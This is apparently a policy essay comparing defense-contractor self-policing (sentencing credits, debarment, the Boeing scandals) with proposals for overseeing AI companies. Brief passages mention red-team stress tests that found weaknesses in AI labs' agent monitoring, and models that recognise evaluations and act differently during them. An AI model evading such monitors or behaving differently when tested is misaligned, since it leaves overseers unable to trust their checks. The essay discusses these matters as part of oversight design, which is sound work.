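| What does the checker examine? | "Yes" answers about procedures | Models, training runs, monitoring and arguments about risk |
| Against what standard? | One questionnaire and one set of attestation procedures | Each company's claims and the evaluator's judgment |
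| What is published by company name? | Nothing | Findings, with redactions |
| Who may end the arrangement? | The industry's steering committee | Each company, by withdrawing access or not renewing a pilot |

The AI arrangements are better on what the checkers examine and what they publish. Some of the checks address the question that the DII's examinations left open. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar results from a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a colleague from Redwood Research. Either company could truthfully have answered yes to a version of question 16, but the stress tests showed where the monitoring failed.

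The DII had the better standard, in the narrow sense that two accountants checking the same company would probably have reached the same answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because they rarely make standardized claims that anyone could cleanly check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Anthropic's numbered claims partly address the first problem, though outsiders still can't measure a phrase like "somewhat unlikely". The DII's experience suggests some caution about standardizing claims, because an industry in a hurry for a standard may settle on whatever is easy to confirm, such as whether a company has a hotline.

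Outsiders have not controlled who does the checking or how long it lasts in either era. This matters most when the findings are bad, because a company that expects good news has little reason to choose a weak evaluator or end an agreement early. The present arrangements have not yet been tested under those conditions. The White House accord commits its signatories to using outside auditors or evaluators, but a company can replace one evaluator with another and still meet that commitment.

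### Checking a test for dangerous capabilities

Suppose an AI company says it tested its latest model before release and found that the model could not help someone make biological weapons, but the testing team had reused an older model's results, as in the earlier example of a skipped safety test. The company should first sign an assertion that names the exact version of the model, the tests, the dates and the results, so that an assessor has something definite to check.

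In a review, the assessor would interview the head of testing and read the test plan and the summary of results. The assessor would learn how the company tests its models but would probably miss the reused results, because the summary would look normal.

In an examination, the assessor would also pull the original logs, check that the version tested was the version released, speak to randomly chosen members of the testing team and rerun a sample of the tests. The version check would probably reveal the mismatch. If the logs matched the company's description of its tests, the assessor could confirm that the company had run them.

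The tests might still be poor. To check, specialists could spend several weeks using different prompts and better tools to try to get more dangerous help from the model than the company's testers did. They could also look for signs that the model recognizes tests and behaves differently during them. The assessor could even train a copy of the model to have a hidden but harmless skill and see whether the company's testers find it. If they don't, a test result showing no dangerous biological weapons ability deserves less confidence.

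All three levels would still miss anything that happened before the tests. Staff may use a model for months before its release, which is why Apollo wants evaluators brought in earlier. A pledge could deal with this by requiring the same tests before wide internal use.

The levels also differ greatly in cost, so a pledge need not require the most expensive one for every claim. It could require an examination of every major release and a test of effectiveness once a year, or whenever a new model is much more capable than the last. The assessor's published report should state which level it used for each claim, since "independently assessed" could describe any of them. The pledge could also require six months' public notice before a company ends the arrangement, with the assessor keeping its access and its right to publish during that time.

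## Lowering penalties for companies that police themselves

An outside assessor may confirm that a compliance program works, but a company must still decide whether it is worth the cost. Since November 1991, the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines, which the defense industry helped to shape, have offered convicted companies lower fines if they had a compliance program or reported their own offenses. Yet courts have almost never granted the discount for a program, and the percentage discount for self-reporting is much smaller for large companies whose senior managers took part in the crime. Most of the penalties that AI companies could face today come with no fixed discount at all.

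### From the defense pledge to the sentencing rules

The Sentencing Commission, the agency that writes federal sentencing rules, began serious work on rules for companies in 1988. Its staff reviewed hundreds of past corporate sentences and found that almost no court had asked whether the company had tried to prevent the offense.

According to Lytton and Swenson (2002), in *The Effective Answer to Corporate Misconduct*, the Sentencing Commission based its definition of an effective program on the defense industry's self-policing principles and chose broad categories of activity over detailed instructions. Winthrop Swenson chaired the task force that drafted the new rules. William Lytton was general counsel of GE Aerospace, which had taken part in the Defense Industry Initiative, and the task force sought advice from companies like his. They date the principles slightly too late, to the aftermath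 of Operation Ill Wind, when contractors had signed the pledge two years before the 1988 searches.

The Sentencing Commission's files support the main claim. Ketanji Brown Jackson, now a Supreme Court justice, and Kathleen Grilli, the commission's general counsel, went through them for *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*. They cite a December 1988 letter from the Pentagon inspector general's office that recommended a written code, ethics training, a hotline, audits, discipline and timely reports to the government. That list nearly summarizes the DII's principles. General Electric wrote in 1989 that a company with a meaningful program deserved substantial mitigation. The general counsel of Martin Marietta, another large contractor, testified in 1990 that with the right incentives, companies could probably deal with wrongdoing better than the government.

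Defense contractors were one influence among several. The president of a shareholder advisory firm was the first to suggest publicly that a program should reduce a company's punishment, and an oil company's witness supplied his own list of what a good program needs. But the contractors already had programs running, which few other industries had in 1988. They also stood to gain, since credit for programs would lower their own fines.

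The credit grew during drafting. One option in the November 1989 draft would have cut the fine by 20 percent for a company with a genuine program. After a hearing in February 1990, the Sentencing Commission's chair suggested starting from a high fine and working down to zero for a "good citizen" corporation. The final rules follow that approach, but the lowest possible fine is a little above zero.

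### What counts as an effective program

The current definition is in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), a chapter of its Guidelines Manual. To qualify, a company must have:

1. standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime;
2. a board that understands and oversees the program, a senior executive with overall responsibility for it, and someone who runs it from day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board;
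3. reasonable safeguards against giving authority to people with a known record of illegal conduct;
4. training for directors, managers and employees;
5. monitoring and audits, periodic evaluation of whether the program works, and a way to report crimes without fear of retaliation;
6. incentives to follow the program, and discipline for people who break the law or fail to take reasonable steps to prevent violations;
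7. a reasonable response to any crime it finds, including changes to the program.

The company must also periodically assess which crimes are likely in its kind of business. The program has to be "generally effective", but a single failure doesn't disqualify it, because otherwise no convicted company could qualify.

A DII member in 1990 would have recognized most of this list. The guidelines go further by requiring a company to evaluate whether its program works, whereas the DII questionnaire asked mainly whether procedures existed. But they have no equivalent of the DII's promise to account to the public or its original requirement of an outside check. A company can keep its evaluation private until it needs to show the results to a prosecutor or a judge.

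The manual's commentary also gives voluntary standards some legal force. A company's failure to follow applicable industry practice weighs against a finding that its program was effective. Once most contractors had hotlines, a contractor without one would have had trouble claiming credit. An industry pledge can therefore become part of the test that courts apply, without any legislature voting on it. If an industry's standards are low, however, courts can make little use of this factor against companies with weak programs.

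### Working out the fine

The calculation has four steps:

1. The court sets a base fine. This is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that depends on the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain, and any loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
2. The court works out the culpability score. Every company starts with 5 points. The court adds points for management involvement, a record of similar offenses, violating a court order and obstructing justice. It subtracts 3 for an effective program. It subtracts 5 if the company promptly reported the offense, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility, or 2 if it only cooperated and accepted responsibility.
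3. The score determines a minimum and a maximum multiplier, and the court multiplies the base fine by each. A score of 5 gives 1 and 2. A score of 10 or more gives 2 and 4, and a score of 0 or less gives 0.05 and 0.2.
4. The judge chooses a fine, normally within that range, and adds any gain that the company hasn't paid back. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2005, judges have had to consider the guidelines but not to follow them.

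For offenses committed since November 1, 2026, offense level 27 carries a base fine of $10 million, up from $8.5 million, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026).

If a company's engineers charged false hours without any manager's knowledge, its score stays at 5. A company with more than 5,000 employees whose senior managers took part in the fraud gets 5 extra points and starts at 10.

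| What the company did | No managers involved (starts at 5) | Large firm, senior managers involved (starts at 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that earns credit | $10–20 million | $20–40 million |
| Cooperated and accepted responsibility once caught | $6–12 million | $16–32 million |
| Had an effective program | $4–8 million | $14–28 million, but normally unavailable |
| Reported the offense, cooperated and accepted responsibility | $0.5–2 million | $10–20 million |
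| Had a program and reported | $0.5–2 million | $4–8 million, but only under an exception |

Self-reporting cuts the fine by 90 to 95 percent when no managers were involved, and by 50 percent at the large firm. If the large firm had also committed a similar crime within the previous five years, its score would start at 12. Because the multipliers stop rising at a score of 10, the first two points of credit would not lower the fine, and reporting would cut it by only 30 percent.

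Lytton and Swenson calculated that a good corporate citizen's fine could be as low as 1.3 percent of a bad one's, which matches the best and worst outcomes in the table, $0.5 million and $40 million.

A company loses credit for its compliance program if it discovers an offense and unreasonably delays reporting it to the government. It also normally gets no credit if senior managers took part in the offense. It can still get credit in that case if the person who runs the program reports directly to the board, the program caught the offense before outsiders did or were likely to, the company promptly told the government, and nobody running the program was involved.

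That exception is well designed because it rewards companies for having the reporting line that the Packard Commission wanted for internal auditors, and it requires evidence that the line worked in a real case. For the large firm, it is worth up to $12 million, the difference between the upper ends of the last two ranges in the table.

### When does reporting pay?

A company that has found a crime can report it and pay a reduced fine for certain, or stay quiet and perhaps pay nothing. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, expresses the choice as an inequality. Reporting pays only if:

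*reduced fine < P × full fine*

Here P is the chance that the government would discover and punish the crime without the company's report. The percentage discount matters more than the dollars saved. By reporting, the large firm saves $10 million at the low end of its range, slightly more than the $9.5 million the other company saves. But it still pays half of the full fine, so reporting lowers its expected fine only if P is above 50 percent. That threshold is only 5 to 10 percent for the company without management involvement, and 70 percent for the large repeat offender.

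Arlen thinks that, without help, the government catches far fewer than a third of hidden financial crimes. Suppose P is exactly one in three. The large firm would pay $10–20 million if it reported the offense, compared with an average of $6.7–13.3 million if it stayed quiet. The other company would pay $0.5–2 million if it reported, compared with an average of $3.3–6.7 million if it stayed quiet. The guidelines therefore work quite well for an offense by a few engineers and badly for one led by senior managers, which may do more harm and be harder to find.

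Two adjustments make reporting look worse. A company that stays quiet can still cooperate if the government catches it, and the large firm would then pay $16–32 million instead of $20–40 million. Compared with that outcome, reporting pays only if P is above 62.5 percent. (Arlen counts the extra points differently and gets 70 percent.)

The other adjustment is for restitution, the repayment of victims, which the discounts don't reduce. Adding $10 million of restitution to every outcome in which the government learns of the crime raises the required P for the company without management involvement from 5–10 percent to 40–52.5 percent. A discount that seemed more than large enough to justify confessing may then be too small, because confessing also means giving back the money. This effect may be smaller if restitution reduces what the company owes in civil suits.

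The same reasoning applies to setting up a program. In one of Arlen's examples, a company expects its staff to commit seven crimes, each with a one in ten chance of punishment. A good program would prevent three of them but raise the chance of punishment for the other four to one in four. If the full fine is $10 million per crime, the company expects to pay $7 million without the program. With the program and a 33 percent discount on fines, it expects to pay $6.7 million in fines plus $1 million for the program itself, or $0.7 million more than without it. The company would break even with a 40 percent discount.

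There are reasonable replies to Arlen. P includes the chance that an employee reports the crime, as well as the chance that the government finds it. In defense contracting, a whistleblower can earn a large share of a False Claims Act recovery, so P may be well above one in three for some frauds. A company may also want to report to protect its reputation or because its directors think it's right. But managers who took part in a crime could go to prison, and no discount on the company's fine will make them eager to report it.

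The Sentencing Commission also had aims other than encouraging reports. It adds points when senior managers take part because it considers their involvement more blameworthy and a breach of trust that grows with the size of the company. That is a good reason for a high starting fine, but it doesn't require a small discount for reporting. If self-reporting cut every fine by 80 percent, the large firm would still pay twice as much as the other company if both reported, and, leaving restitution aside, it would have a reason to report whenever P was above 20 percent.

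### Eleven companies in thirty years

Courts have rarely applied these discounts. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, counted 4,946 organizations sentenced in federal courts from fiscal 1992 through 2021. Only 11, about 0.2 percent, received credit for an effective program, and 89.6 percent had no program of any kind. The full reduction for self-reporting went to 1.5 percent.

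The pattern continued in fiscal 2025. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* covers 110 cases from that year, 36 of which have data on the fine calculation. Of those 36 organizations, one had an effective program and none had reported its own offense.

Lytton and Swenson had already looked at sentencing data in 2002 and concluded that "compliance programs work", because companies with rigorous programs almost never faced criminal charges. Swenson had led the drafting and by then advised companies on compliance, so he had some stake in that conclusion. It also doesn't follow from the data, because sentencing records contain only convicted organizations, and a company with a good program can stay out of them for reasons other than good conduct.

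Conviction data could make programs look extremely effective even if they prevented nothing. Suppose 500 companies have programs and 500 don't, and 50 in each group commit a crime. Prosecutors treat a program as a reason for leniency, so they charge all 50 offenders without programs but only 2 of those with them. If courts convict all 52, 96 percent of the convicted companies will have no program.

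Company size also skews the data. About 70 percent of the sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms often have no formal program whether or not they break the law. The median fine was $100,000 and the average was more than $9 million, so a few very large fines raised the average. To learn whether programs prevent crime, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without them, including companies that were never prosecuted.

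The data show that courts have hardly ever lowered a fine because an organization had a program. Judges have far more often ordered programs, requiring about one in five organizations sentenced since fiscal 2000 to set one up. Companies nevertheless adopted programs in large numbers after 1991. A new association of corporate ethics officers grew from 12 members in 1992 to more than 800 in 2002. Lawyers may have persuaded their clients that the chance of a lower fine was worth having, but prosecutors soon gave companies a stronger reason to adopt programs.

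### Prosecutors take over

In June 1999, Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, sent federal prosecutors a memo on when to charge a company. It encouraged them to consider the company's compliance program and whether the company had reported the crime and cooperated. A company that did well on these points might avoid a criminal conviction and the sentencing guidelines.

Prosecutors have increasingly used deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements in such cases. They file charges under the first kind but drop them if the company meets the agreement's terms for a set period, while under the second they don't file charges at all. The company usually pays a penalty either way and often has to improve its program. Arlen sees the shift as a sign that the Justice Department found the guidelines' incentives too weak.

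The early policy was vague. Lytton and Swenson complained that the department had no formal standards for judging programs and, when announcing charges, almost never said whether it had examined the company's program. A company can't respond to an incentive if it doesn't know how prosecutors will apply it. The department has since published the questions its prosecutors ask about whether a program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice.

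The May 2025 version of the Criminal Division's Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy also made the rewards more predictable. The division will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses a crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company still has to give up its gains and compensate victims. If aggravating circumstances call for a criminal resolution, the company will generally get a non-prosecution agreement and a penalty 75 percent below the bottom of the guideline range.

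That changes the result for the large firm. After credit for self-reporting, the bottom of its range is $10 million, and a 75 percent cut leaves $2.5 million. By the simple version of Arlen's test, reporting now saves the firm money if its chance of getting caught is above 12.5 percent, down from 50 percent. The true threshold is higher because a firm that cooperates after getting caught can also receive a discount of up to 50 percent. With the full discount, it would pay $8 million, and reporting would save money only if the chance of getting caught was above about 31 percent. This is still a much better offer than the one in the guidelines.

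The drawback is that prosecutors make the important judgment, whether a compliance program deserves leniency, in private. A judge who grants credit for a program has to apply a published standard, and the result enters the sentencing data, but a prosecutor who declines a case may leave little public record of why the program deserved leniency. Outsiders then can't easily tell whether the department rewarded a real program or a cosmetic one.

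### The duty of directors

The guidelines also influenced the law on company directors. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, shareholders of a health care company sued its directors over violations by employees. The Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement and explained that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting legal violations to them. Lytton and Swenson count the opinion among the most important endorsements of compliance programs, since having such a program could decide whether directors are personally liable.

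Shareholders rarely win these cases. They have to show that the board made no real effort to set up such a system, or knowingly ignored problems the system reported. An honest effort protects the directors even if it fails. But in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no system for overseeing food safety. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar claim over airplane safety proceed against the directors of Boeing.

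This duty matters for AI companies because Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations. If food safety is central to an ice cream company, model safety is surely central to a company that builds frontier models. A board that never received safety reports would be in a weak legal position, particularly now that state laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks. If the board received the reports and made a bad decision in good faith, it would probably be protected. The duty therefore gives directors much more reason to demand information than to stop a risky release.

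### What could an AI company's program reduce today?

In the earlier example, an AI company's testing team reused an older model's results on biological weapons. Skipping the test is not in itself a federal crime, so the sentencing guidelines don't apply, and the company's safety program earns it no credit. That could change if the company had sold the model to the Pentagon and falsely certified that it had done the test. In the manual's example of gain from cost savings, a defense contractor doesn't test its product properly, and its gain is the money it saved on testing. For an AI company this might be a few hundred thousand dollars, an amount that has almost no relation to the danger of the untested model.

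California and New York can penalize large developers that break their transparency laws, but neither law has anything like the culpability score. Suppose a company faces California's maximum penalty of $1 million and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of getting caught. Staying silent would cost it $100,000 on average, so it would save money by disclosing only if that reduced the penalty below $100,000. The state could promise such a discount or raise the chance of detection through assessors and protected whistleblowers.

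The European Union comes closest to formally rewarding companies that police themselves. When the European Commission fines a developer of general-purpose models under the AI Act, it must take into account commitments the company has made under a code of practice. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3 percent of that, or €600 million, so even a modest reduction would exceed the largest penalty in either state.

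But the Act doesn't specify how much a commitment lowers a penalty, so an AI company's lawyer can only guess, while a defense contractor's lawyer can work out the value of self-reporting from a table. It is also unclear how the European Commission should treat a company that signed the code and then ignored it. Giving credit for the signature alone would repeat the mistake of treating a written code as a working program. The Commission could avoid this by publishing a range of discounts and reserving the largest for companies that found and disclosed their own violations.

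Deception law, by contrast, can penalize a company for breaking a promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. It usually can't impose a fine for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion after the agency accused it of violating an earlier order about its privacy promises. Investors can sue separately if a false statement misled them and cost them money.

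These laws make precise promises riskier than vague ones. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in Cigna, a health insurer, over its statements about integrity and compliance, partly because they were too general for investors to rely on. An AI company that promises to "take safety seriously" therefore faces little risk from such a suit, while one that falsely says it tested a particular model on a particular date could be held liable. Companies should be liable for false claims like that, but the risk gives them a reason to avoid the checkable commitments that a good voluntary scheme needs. A scheme could offset this by requiring members to make precise commitments.

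People harmed by an AI system can also sue its developer, for instance for negligence. A serious safety program might help show that the company took reasonable care, but it might also produce the most damaging evidence, such as a memo in which an engineer warned of the failure that later occurred. Lytton and Swenson described the same problem for ordinary companies in 2002. Companies had no assurance that the government or a private plaintiff wouldn't use a frank internal audit against them, so many avoided evaluating their programs seriously. Reducing one penalty also does little if the others stay the same. Lytton and Swenson pointed out that a contractor with a good program might receive a nominal criminal fine for fraud and still owe a very large civil penalty under the False Claims Act.

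### The proposals in Congress

Congress could create both the penalties and the discounts. According to Transformer's December 2026 review, each of the three major bills then before Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the defense industry's model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, seven weeks after the 269-page discussion draft it grew out of (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). The original version required independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent audits could supply the evidence needed to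 justify lower penalties, since a regulator could see, before anything went wrong, which companies' programs worked. Without binding standards, though, an auditor may have little to measure a company against except its own promises.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Under that system, the natural reward for a good program is faster review, which a regulator could offer a company if its earlier test results had held up under outside checks. For a company in a close race, a month's delay may matter more than a fine. The danger is that a trusted company would get the least scrutiny just as its models became more capable, so it should have to earn the regulator's confidence again with each major model.

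The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

Arlen's argument applies most directly to that liability rule. A developer that has to pay for any harm its models cause has a strong reason to prevent it. But close monitoring also produces the logs that would prove the case against the developer, so it might prefer to watch its models less carefully. Congress could address this by separating compensation from punishment, as the sentencing guidelines do. Victims would receive full compensation in every case. If a developer detected the harmful behavior itself and reported it within days, any additional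 penalty would fall steeply, by a percentage fixed in advance. The reduction would be the same even if senior executives were involved.

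## Punishing a supplier the government needs

Suspension and debarment are the strongest sanctions in federal purchasing because the contractor loses the government as a customer instead of just paying a fine. But they are hard to use against a company whose rockets or AI models the government can't easily get elsewhere. The evidence suggests that the largest defense contractors have mostly come through fraud cases with little damage. In 2026 the Pentagon did exclude a leading AI company, which nobody had accused of fraud, because the company refused to drop its limits on military use.

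### How exclusion works

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, each agency has an official who decides whether to suspend or debar contractors, and one agency's decision binds the whole executive branch. The official is supposed to protect the government and leave punishment to the courts, so the decision depends on whether the company is responsible now, meaning honest and competent enough to receive public money.

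| | Suspension | Debarment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Adequate evidence of misconduct, such as an indictment, and an immediate need to protect the government | A conviction, a civil judgment, or proof that serious misconduct more likely than not took place |
| Length | Until the investigation or court case ends; normally 12 months at most, or 18 at the Justice Department's request, if nobody starts legal proceedings | Generally up to three years |
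| Chance to respond | 30 days, after the suspension has taken effect | 30 days before the final decision, but the company can't win new contracts in the meantime |

An excluded company normally keeps its existing contracts. An agency can also award it new work if the agency's head finds a compelling reason and explains it in writing.

If prosecutors indict the contractor whose engineers charged their hours to the wrong contract, the official could suspend the company immediately. The company would then try to show that it already had sound controls, reported the fraud itself, repaid the money and dismissed the manager, all of which the regulation counts in its favor. An official who is mostly convinced may offer an administrative agreement, often for three years. The company typically agrees to accept an outside monitor, improve its compliance program and report regularly. Breaching the agreement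 is grounds for debarment.

A compliance program probably helps a company more in a debarment decision than in court, where only 11 organizations in thirty years had their fines lowered for having one. But the emphasis on present responsibility favors large companies. They can replace executives and pay for a new program within months, whereas a firm with 20 employees may depend on the person who committed the fraud.

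### Boeing's two scandals

In the late 1990s, Boeing was competing with Lockheed Martin to build the Air Force's next generation of rockets. Boeing had hired an engineer from Lockheed, and thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents ended up at Boeing. In 1998 the Air Force awarded Boeing 19 of the 28 launches. Boeing dismissed the engineer and a colleague the next year, but at first it revealed only a small part of the Lockheed material it held.

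In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three of Boeing's launch units and moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, to Lockheed. The suspension lasted about twenty months, but the Air Force granted waivers that let the suspended units take on some launch work, and the rest of Boeing could bid as usual. Boeing remained the Pentagon's second-largest contractor.

The other scandal involved Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force purchasing official. In 2000 Boeing gave jobs to her daughter and future son-in-law at her request. Two years later she discussed a job for herself with Michael Sears, the company's chief financial officer, while she was still handling Boeing's business, including a plan to lease 100 refueling tankers for more than $20 billion. She joined Boeing in January 2003. That November, after an internal investigation, Boeing fired both her and Sears. Druyun admitted that she had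 favored the company in several negotiations. She went to prison for nine months and Sears for four months, and Congress stopped the lease.

The 2006 settlement covered both matters. Boeing paid $565 million to settle civil claims and a $50 million penalty under an agreement that spared it criminal charges. The total was about 1 percent of its revenue that year.

Boeing was a DII signatory, but its chief financial officer still broke the rules on hiring officials. Membership in an ethics initiative therefore can't assure a customer that a particular company is honest. A single case can't show whether the DII reduced misconduct overall, though, because nobody knows how Boeing would have behaved without it. Supporters of self-governance can fairly cite Boeing's own investigation, which exposed Sears and Druyun. The partial disclosure in 1999 supports the critics, since a company that discloses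 a problem may still be hiding most of it.

The launch suspension was a real penalty largely because Lockheed also built rockets. In December 2006, with the Pentagon's support, Boeing and Lockheed merged their launch businesses into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance. The Air Force then had no other supplier for its most important launches until SpaceX qualified in 2015. If the stolen documents had come to light in 2008, the Air Force could not have moved the seven launches to a rival.

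### Do large contractors escape lightly?

By the industry's standards, Boeing's punishment was fairly severe. *Fraud in the DoD* (McLaughlin and Rowe, 2019) gives two milder examples. In 1985, General Dynamics received $892.2 million in new contracts on the day the government lifted its suspension. In 1989, after Boeing mishandled Pentagon planning documents, the government barred only the company's Washington office, which supplied no goods or services.

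The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has long complained that agencies are reluctant to exclude large contractors. POGO says that only about 7 percent of the more than 2,100 resolved cases in its misconduct database were criminal prosecutions, and that an employee went to jail in about 2 percent. These figures don't prove the complaint, because the database covers many kinds of misconduct and most of the cases may not have deserved prosecution.

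A better test compares large and small contractors after similar accusations. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, did this with share prices. Their sample had 249 alleged fraud cases from 1983 to 1995 at 98 companies, and 396 press reports of investigations, indictments, suspensions and the like. For each report they estimated the abnormal return:

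*abnormal return = the share's actual return − the return expected from the market's movement*

If the market rises 1 percent and a share that normally moves with it falls 2 percent, the abnormal return is −3 percent. Investors' estimates of future fines, legal bills and lost contracts affect this number, so it measures the expected penalty better than the fine alone does.

News of fraud reduced the accused companies' value on average. But the fall was significantly smaller for those among the top 100 defense contractors than for the others, even after Karpoff and colleagues controlled for firm size, the characteristics of the fraud and previous offenses. Firms outside the top 100 also lost government revenue afterward, and their losses were related to how much of their revenue came from the government. Top-100 firms had negligible changes in both share value and government revenue.

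The revenue result matters because share prices alone could mislead. Investors may have already expected fraud at a famous contractor with a long record, in which case the news would have little effect on the share price even if the penalty was heavy. The fact that the large contractors kept their government business is harder to explain away.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, studied what agencies bought after an accusation. They examined the four years around each of 296 whistleblower suits filed under the False Claims Act between 2000 and 2012. Because the filing dates varied, they could compare changes at newly accused firms with those at firms nobody had accused at that point. They drew the cases from court filings rather than press reports, which tend to favor sensational stories.

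Agencies did not reduce the total value of their contracts with accused firms, but they replaced about 14 percent of their cost-reimbursing contracts with fixed-price ones. A company can't profit from false time cards if the price is fixed. After cases that ended in a settlement, though, agencies reduced the value of their contracts by about 15 percent.

So agencies do respond, and more strongly once an investigation has found something. This suggests that contractors lose at least some business over fraud. The result doesn't contradict Karpoff and colleagues' finding about the top 100, because the 15 percent is an average over many kinds of firms in a later period.

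### Do fines deter them?

McLaughlin and Rowe, both Air Force investigators, wrote a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School on whether fines deter fraud by contractors. They collected 511 fraud cases from 1995 to 2018, involving 96 contractors and $13.5 billion in fines. They found little or no relationship between a company's fines and its later fraud, and concluded that fines, as the government uses them, don't change behavior.

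The thesis has useful descriptive figures. By its count, the ten largest contractors had 332 cases and paid $7.4 billion in penalties over 24 years, or less than 5 percent of what the Pentagon awarded them in 2018 alone. (The drug distributor McKesson paid more than any weapons maker, so the total probably isn't all military fraud.)

The statistical result deserves much less weight. The regression covers only 2012 to 2017, with 1,021 observations, each of one company in one year. It leaves out companies that had merged or closed by 2018, and it counts only frauds the government caught. In McLaughlin and Rowe's preferred estimate, $100 million in fines is associated with a 7-percentage-point lower chance of fraud in the same year, with a margin of error of about 13 points. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile deterrent effect.

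The data also seem to contain errors. About 213 of the 1,021 observations involved fraud, so the fraud variable should average about 0.21, but McLaughlin and Rowe report 0.784. They may have swapped the codes for fraud and no fraud, which would reverse the sign of the estimates.

A test of deterrence also needs to compare each year's fraud with fines from earlier years. McLaughlin and Rowe did this for gaps of one to five years, but their sample shrank by only one observation for each additional year. It should have shrunk by about one per company, because the data set has no earlier fines to compare with each company's first years. McLaughlin and Rowe may therefore have matched some companies' fraud with other companies' fines. We can't conclude from this study whether fines deter defense contractors.

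### Why the largest firms might fare better

Karpoff and colleagues call the top-100 firms influential, but a high rank could protect a company in several ways.

Political influence is the least flattering explanation for leniency. Brogaard, Denes and Duchin found that politically influential firms win more and larger contracts, face looser oversight and manage to renegotiate terms. McLaughlin and Rowe report that the top 20 defense contractors hired more than 645 former officials, officers and members of Congress in fiscal 2016. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to go easy on a future employer, as Druyun did. But *Political Connections of the Boards of Directors* (Wang 2014) found that excess profits were less pronounced at politically connected defense contractors, the opposite of what simple corruption would predict.

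A lack of substitutes could produce the same leniency even if every official were honest. If only one yard can build a submarine, excluding its owner could harm the Navy more than the fraud did. Replacing a supplier can worsen performance even where rivals exist. *Antitrust Enforcement and Product Market Dynamics*, by Brogaard, Coviello and colleagues, found that when the Justice Department acted against anticompetitive conduct in government purchasing, other contractors gained market share but performance in those markets got worse, especially among new entrants.

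Large firms may also commit less serious frauds, or have better programs that help persuade an official they have reformed. Karpoff and colleagues controlled for the characteristics of each fraud, which makes the first explanation less likely, though a press report may not show how serious a fraud was.

The lack of substitutes seems to best explain the Boeing case, in which the Air Force punished the company where it had an alternative and granted waivers where it needed the launches. For the industry as a whole, the studies can't separate the effect of being hard to replace from the effect of influence, because the firms with the most lobbyists also tend to be the hardest to replace. A useful test would compare top-100 contractors whose products, such as trucks, are also available from other suppliers with top-100 contractors that are the only source of theirs. If influence protects them,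 both groups should receive light punishment.

Stricter conflict-of-interest rules can reduce a supplier's political influence, but they won't help an agency sanction a supplier it can't replace.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A department that wants frontier models from American companies has few other suppliers to choose from. A model is in principle easier to replace than a shipyard, because an agency can send the same request to a different company's model. But agencies and their contractors build a model into other software, test it and train staff on it, which makes it harder to replace.

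Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the court's account of what followed:

- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.
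- February 24: Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term. It refused on February 26.
- March 3: Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. Anthropic received the notice by email the next day.
- March 6: The department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

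The exclusion also covers defense contractors' use of Claude on Pentagon work. The "supply-chain risk" label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

The Pentagon argues that the military should decide which lawful missions it carries out, and that a supplier that objects to some of them could interfere. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this argument in his opinion for the majority of a federal appeals court in Washington. He wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it wouldn't perform functions the department considered necessary and authorized by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A commander can't easily inspect a model for hidden limits,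 and a limit discovered during an operation could get people killed.

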